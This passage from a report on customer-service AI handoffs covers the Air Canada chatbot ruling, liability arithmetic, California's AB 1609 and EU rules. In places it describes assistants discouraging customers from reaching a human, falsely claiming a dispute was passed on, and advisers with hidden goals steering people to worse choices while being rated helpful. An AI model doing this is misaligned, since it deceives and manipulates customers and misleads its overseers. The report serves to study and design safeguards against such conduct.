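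Code should also act on clear requests for a human. If a button puts the customer in the queue, the assistant can't talk her out of joining it, even if its training has rewarded avoiding handoffs. The button will cause some needless handoffs, which lengthen the wait for everyone. The company can also still hide or remove it.

### Finding the customers who gave up

To find missed handoffs, a company has to review conversations the assistant did not hand off, including those that customers abandoned. A random sample works better than a review of complaints, because people who give up may never complain. If reading a conversation takes two minutes at 75 cents a minute, checking 400 costs the shop $600. If 8 of them should have gone to a human, the true rate of missed handoffs among such conversations is probably between 1% and 4%.

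Rare problems need a much larger sample. If a problem affects a share *f* of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the assistant wrongly discourages a handoff in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 400 conversations has a 33% chance of including such a case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations and costs $4,500. The reviewers shouldn't earn a bonus for containment, because it would give them a reason to ignore the cases they find.

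Software can help choose conversations for review, but it can't replace the random sample. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to separate replies that exploited a customer's circumstances from other sales pressure. The best model was right 83% of the time, while general-purpose language models without special training averaged at most 62%. On replies from the openly available models, the detector missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had said the opposite. A shop should therefore review more conversations in which customers mention distress or money worries.

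In such a review, strangers read some customers' most personal messages. The shop can remove names and payment details first, but not the circumstances that the reviewer needs to judge. Reviewing more of these conversations also takes the most privacy from customers who are in the most difficulty.

The company also needs a measure that counts unsolved problems. If a handoff costs the shop 6 dollars and an unsolved problem costs it 60, then 100 conversations with the good assistant in the containment example cost 120 dollars. The same number with the weak assistant cost 1,920 dollars, or 300 if it offers a human sooner. Offering a human sooner is cheaper whenever an unsolved problem costs more than the 6-dollar handoff.

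Customer ratings alone can't provide this measure. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden goal made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

The shop could instead check its records for the promised refund and ask a random sample of customers a few days later whether the problem was solved. This gives honest customers one more message to deal with, and many won't answer it. The shop should report unanswered cases as unknown, because counting them as solved would again reward the shop when customers give up.

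## Who is responsible when a handoff fails or never comes?

A customer who never gets her 60 dollars back may blame the shop, the company that built its assistant, or the human agent who took over. Existing rulings deal mainly with what an assistant tells a customer, and a complaint about a late or missing handoff is harder to take to court.

### What the assistant tells a customer

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied on 17 November, and was still exchanging emails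 with the airline the following February.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

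He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The figure should have been 670.88 based on the fares and taxes he lists, but he made two addition errors of ten dollars each.

Moffatt had no trouble reaching a human. On the day of the first booking, an employee quoted Moffatt a fare of about 380 dollars each way by phone, though nothing shows that the employee mentioned when to apply. In February, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Even with that admission and a screenshot, Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to get the money.

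The ruling has a narrow reach. Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* points out that the tribunal hears claims of up to 5,000 dollars, and Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that produced its terms might do better.

The case also depended on a false statement. An assistant that keeps suggesting one more thing to try may never say anything untrue, in which case the customer's claim would fail at the second of the five steps. A false promise of a handoff fits the test much better. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that it has passed on her dispute when it hasn't, and she misses her bank's deadline because she believed it. She can then point to a misleading statement, her reliance on it and a loss. Applying the ruling here would extend it to a situation Rivers didn't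 have to consider.

### How liability changes the threshold

Rules about who pays for mistakes affect handoffs because they change what a mistake costs the company. Let *A* be the company's cost when the assistant is wrong and *H* its cost when a human agent is wrong. With *p* and *q* as the chances that the assistant and the human agent are right, the company saves money by handing over when

(1 − *p*) × *A* > *c_l* + (1 − *q*) × *H*.

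The table applies this to the double charge, where an agent's time costs 6 dollars, the agent is right 95% of the time, and a mistake does 60 dollars of harm.

| Who bears the harm | *A* | *H* | The shop hands over when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, whoever made the mistake | $60 | $60 | 0.85 |
| The shop for the assistant's mistakes, an outside contractor for its agents' mistakes | $60 | $0 | 0.90 |
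| The customer, whoever made the mistake | $0 | $0 | Never |
| The shop, but only one wronged customer in ten makes a claim | $6 | $6 | Never |

In the second row, the shop hands over more often because the blame passes to the contractor along with the conversation. A contractor that notices this will add the expected 3 dollars to its price, which brings the threshold back to 0.85. The third row shows the rule Air Canada argued for, under which a company's only reason to pay for a human agent would be to protect its reputation.

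The last row matters most in practice. Few people will go to a tribunal over 60 dollars, so a right to sue does little to change a company's handoff rule, even if every customer who sues wins. Lost goodwill adds to the shop's cost, but it adds less where customers can't easily switch to a competitor.

Stricter liability also needs more staff. If the shop raises its threshold without hiring anyone, customers pay for the extra care by waiting.

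### The human who takes over late

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who gets the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that blaming the operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation.

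Human agents can also be blamed for handoffs that came too late. In Taobao's experiment, chats with a late, emotional handoff got ratings about 0.93 points lower than similar chats that a human had handled throughout. Suppose two equally good agents each take 40 chats from the assistant, but the first gets five frustrated customers and the second gets ten. If each frustrated customer's rating is 0.93 points lower, the second agent's average will be about 0.12 points below the first's. A manager who ranks agents by rating would penalize the second agent for being assigned more frustrated customers.

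Agents can still make a bad conversation worse, and a company that excused them from all responsibility would give them no reason to do better. It is fairer to judge agents only on what they could still change when they took over. If the assistant sent a refund to the wrong card before the handoff, the agent didn't cause the loss but should act once the customer mentions it.

This division of blame shouldn't matter to the customer. Rivers treated Air Canada as one party and never asked which employee or program was at fault. The danger to agents comes mainly from inside the company, through ratings, bonuses and dismissals, or from a dispute between a company and its contractor, like the one between Clorox and Cognizant.

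### California's right to reach a person

Since lawsuits over small sums are rare, some lawmakers have tried to guarantee the handoff itself. California's governor signed one such bill, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly US revenue, whether or not they use a chatbot. It protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, a covered business must give them a simple way, such as a menu choice or a spoken request, to ask for a human agent on every channel where it offers customer service.

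When a customer asks for a human agent, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an agent, it must also try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and her total waiting time to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

The law also forbids covered businesses from presenting a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial.

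AB 1609 exempts free services, hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for business clients, and telephone and water services that comply with state utility rules. It also excuses a business that fails to comply because of an outage, an emergency or something else beyond its control. The law probably wouldn't help a Californian with the same problem as the man who spent days asking Facebook's assistant to fix his page, because his account is free.

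Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether ten neglected customers count as ten violations or one. A single $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. If each of a thousand neglected customers counted as a violation, the maximum penalties would total nearly $10 million, or 2%.

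The good-faith standard also lets a company miss the 15-minute deadline in some cases without breaking the law. The company meets that standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance.

With ten agents and 70 handoffs an hour, the average wait at the shoe shop is 9.3 minutes, well within the time limit. But by the Erlang formula, about 22% of customers would wait longer than 15 minutes. An eleventh agent, at 45 dollars an hour, would cut that to about 2%. A company that didn't want to hire could offer appointments to the customers it couldn't reach in time, or even to everyone, since an appointment also satisfies the law.

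### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill was much stricter at first. In January, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, from the assemblymember's office, described a duty to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request. Business groups read the March version as also limiting each hold to five minutes and total hold time to ten.

In April Zbur softened the bill by changing the five minutes to 15 and requiring only a good-faith effort, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). That version still required companies to tell customers the estimated wait. It also let customers choose between connecting as soon as possible and making an appointment, and between text, email and phone. The final law has none of these provisions, so the company now decides whether a customer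 gets a connection or an appointment. By the end of June, legislators had also removed the attorney general's power to write detailed rules and halved the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include many customer service workers. It argued that assistants trap customers in loops and put workers' jobs at risk. Supporting unions gave the example of someone whose health suffers because they can't reach a pharmacist or health care professional, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). That is a strong reason for a right to reach a human, but the final law does little for such patients. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, and pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

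TechEquity, an advocacy group, argued more broadly that people deserve human support "when it matters". Customers are willing to give up time to avoid being passed on, which suggests that many would agree. The unions also have an interest in keeping jobs. That doesn't weaken their argument about customers, but it may explain why they preferred a right to a human over, say, a duty to solve problems within a set time.

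The business groups opposed the June version in the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). They argued that time limits push agents to hurry, force companies to staff for the busiest hour, and make it harder to put urgent cases first. They also argued that secure online tools can be better than a phone call for checking a customer's identity.

A fraud victim should go ahead of someone asking about a parcel, so the concern about urgent cases is reasonable. Offering appointments mostly resolves it, because a company can connect the fraud victim immediately and give the other customer a time the next day. Staffing for the peak costs money, although in the shop's case one extra agent would be enough.

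InternetWorks, a group of internet companies, warned that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties towards all users, so companies might go back to help pages and forums. The final text largely removes this incentive to drop chatbots, because the duty no longer depends on having one and doesn't cover free services.

The business groups got some other changes they wanted, such as defining residence by account address and listing power cuts and outages as excuses. They did not get a rule letting the assistant try to help first. Under the final law, a customer can ask for a human in her first message.

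### European and New York rules

The European Union gives consumers no general right to a human agent, although news reports in July 2026 could suggest otherwise. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, told Irish listeners that "shoppers" would soon have such a right. The Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described a right that applies when people shop by phone, but the minister it quoted spoke of financial products and services.

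The minister's description was the accurate one. The EU directive behind the Irish rules covers financial services bought at a distance, for example online, so it does not help someone who has paid twice for a pair of shoes. According to the European Parliament, a customer dealing with a chatbot or automated advice can ask for human help to understand how the contract would affect her finances. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* explains that she has this right before she signs and, where there is good reason, afterwards, though more specific laws can take precedence. Countries had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), so Ireland signed its rules two weeks late.

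The EU's Consumer Rights Directive imposes a broader duty on online sellers, who must let customers contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. In a 2019 case about Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sellers don't always have to display a telephone number, and that online chat or a callback can be enough if it is quick, efficient and easy to find. The chatbot vendor Unless concludes that a good chatbot can pass this test, but that one that customers can't get past may not. That reading seems sensible, but the case was about telephone numbers, and Unless's chatbots include a handoff feature.

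Data protection law also gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. A refused loan would probably qualify, but a refused 10-dollar credit for a late parcel would not. The reviewer has to be able to change the decision, so a company can't satisfy this right just by providing someone to talk to.

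The EU may introduce a general right to a human contact person. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposed overhaul of EU consumer law. Elisabeth Grossmann, a member of the European Parliament for the Austrian party SPÖ, welcomed the planned right (SPÖ, 2026). She gave the example of passengers who seek compensation for a cancelled flight and give up after repeated, fruitless exchanges with a chatbot.

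The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act came into force. For certain widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of 500 million dollars, the maximum fine would be 30 million dollars, equal to 3,000 of California's higher penalties.

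Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 without waiting for the EU. The law gives customers of large companies a right to speak to a person and sets a target of answering most calls within three minutes. New York City's chatbot rules were still a proposal when Davy described them.

### Reaching a person who can decide

A customer can reach a human agent within 15 minutes and still not get the problem resolved. In their letter, the business groups asked whether any live representative would satisfy California's time limit, or only someone able to resolve the problem, such as a fraud or language specialist. The final text defines a customer service agent simply as a person who provides service or support, and doesn't require that person to have the power to grant a refund.

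Suppose the shop's first agent can't approve the customer's refund and transfers her to someone who can. If she waits 9.3 minutes for each of them and talks to each for 8, she spends 34.6 minutes, worth $17.30 at 50 cents a minute. A customer owed $15 would do better to give up. Yet neither wait exceeds 15 minutes, so the shop stayed within California's limits.

Requiring a qualified person within 15 minutes would cost much more than it appears to. Splitting agents into small teams lengthens waits, because one team's customers can wait while another team's agents are idle. With 60 handoffs an hour, customers wait 1.6 minutes on average if ten agents can each handle anything. If the shop divides the same agents and work into five specialist teams of two, the average wait rises to about 14 minutes, and a third of customers wait longer than 15.

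If every agent could approve everything, an impostor would need to deceive only one of them. As a compromise, a law could require that the first human agent either be able to decide or tell the customer who will decide and by when. Moffatt would then have been given a date for an answer when he first applied. Companies that already have someone with the authority to decide could easily comply, and the rule would expose those that don't.

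### What records an outsider needs

A prosecutor, tribunal or auditor needs more than the transcript to judge whether a company handled a handoff properly. The table lists what the shop could record about the double charge if the customer asks for a human at a busy time.

| Entry | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer typed "I want a person" | Whether the shop acts on clear requests |
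| Confidence and threshold | 0.82, with the threshold at 0.77 | How far the busy queue had lowered the standard |
| Time of the request | 14:02 | When the wait began |
| Wait | 14 minutes | Whether the shop kept to its time limit |
| History passed on | Full chat and both payment records, opened at 14:16 | Whether the customer had to start again |
| Who could decide | The agent, for refunds up to 100 dollars | Whether this handoff could have solved the problem |
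| Outcome | Refund sent at 14:24, received five days later | Whether it did |

Program code should record the times, the trigger and the threshold, because a language model's later explanation of why it handed over the conversation may be wrong. The confidence figure shows whether the assistant followed its rule, but an outsider can judge whether a confidence of 0.82 was realistic only by checking how often the assistant was right in similar cases.

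The record also has to start with the customer's request, not the agent's reply. Suppose 100 customers ask for a human. The shop connects 70 within the 15-minute limit and 10 later, and 20 give up. A record that starts with the agent's reply leaves out those 20, so the shop appears to have met the limit for 70 of 80 customers, or 88%. When all 100 requests are counted, the shop can show that it met the limit for only 70%.

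Responsibility is harder to trace when an employee helps in the background. CHAP, the draft protocol that Shahid and colleagues published in June 2026, helps by giving each question to an employee a deadline and a default answer. Suppose the assistant asks the billing team at 14:00 whether the second payment is a hold. The deadline is 14:02, and the default is to put the customer in the queue for a human agent. If Ana in billing replies at 14:01 that the charge is real, the decision is hers. If nobody replies, the default applies, and the company is responsible for the result because it chose the default.

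A company that stored the question, the deadline, the default and any reply could show which of these happened. It should also store when the question appeared on Ana's screen. Otherwise, if she saw it only five seconds before the deadline, the record would suggest that she had two minutes to think and ignored the customer. A system meant to keep a human involved could then turn her into a moral crumple zone.

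AB 1609 doesn't require companies to keep such records, but they have good reason to. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call. Without a log of requests and waits, a company in California may find it similarly hard to convince a prosecutor that it made a good-faith effort.

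Detailed records also keep customers' private messages in storage for longer. The shop can reduce the risk by storing the times and decisions separately from the chat. It could then keep those for years and delete the chat sooner, unless the customer has complained. It would still have to keep the chat for more than a few weeks. Moffatt applied for the refund in November 2022 and got a decision in February 2024, so an airline that deleted its chats after 90 days would have had only the passenger's screenshot to go by.
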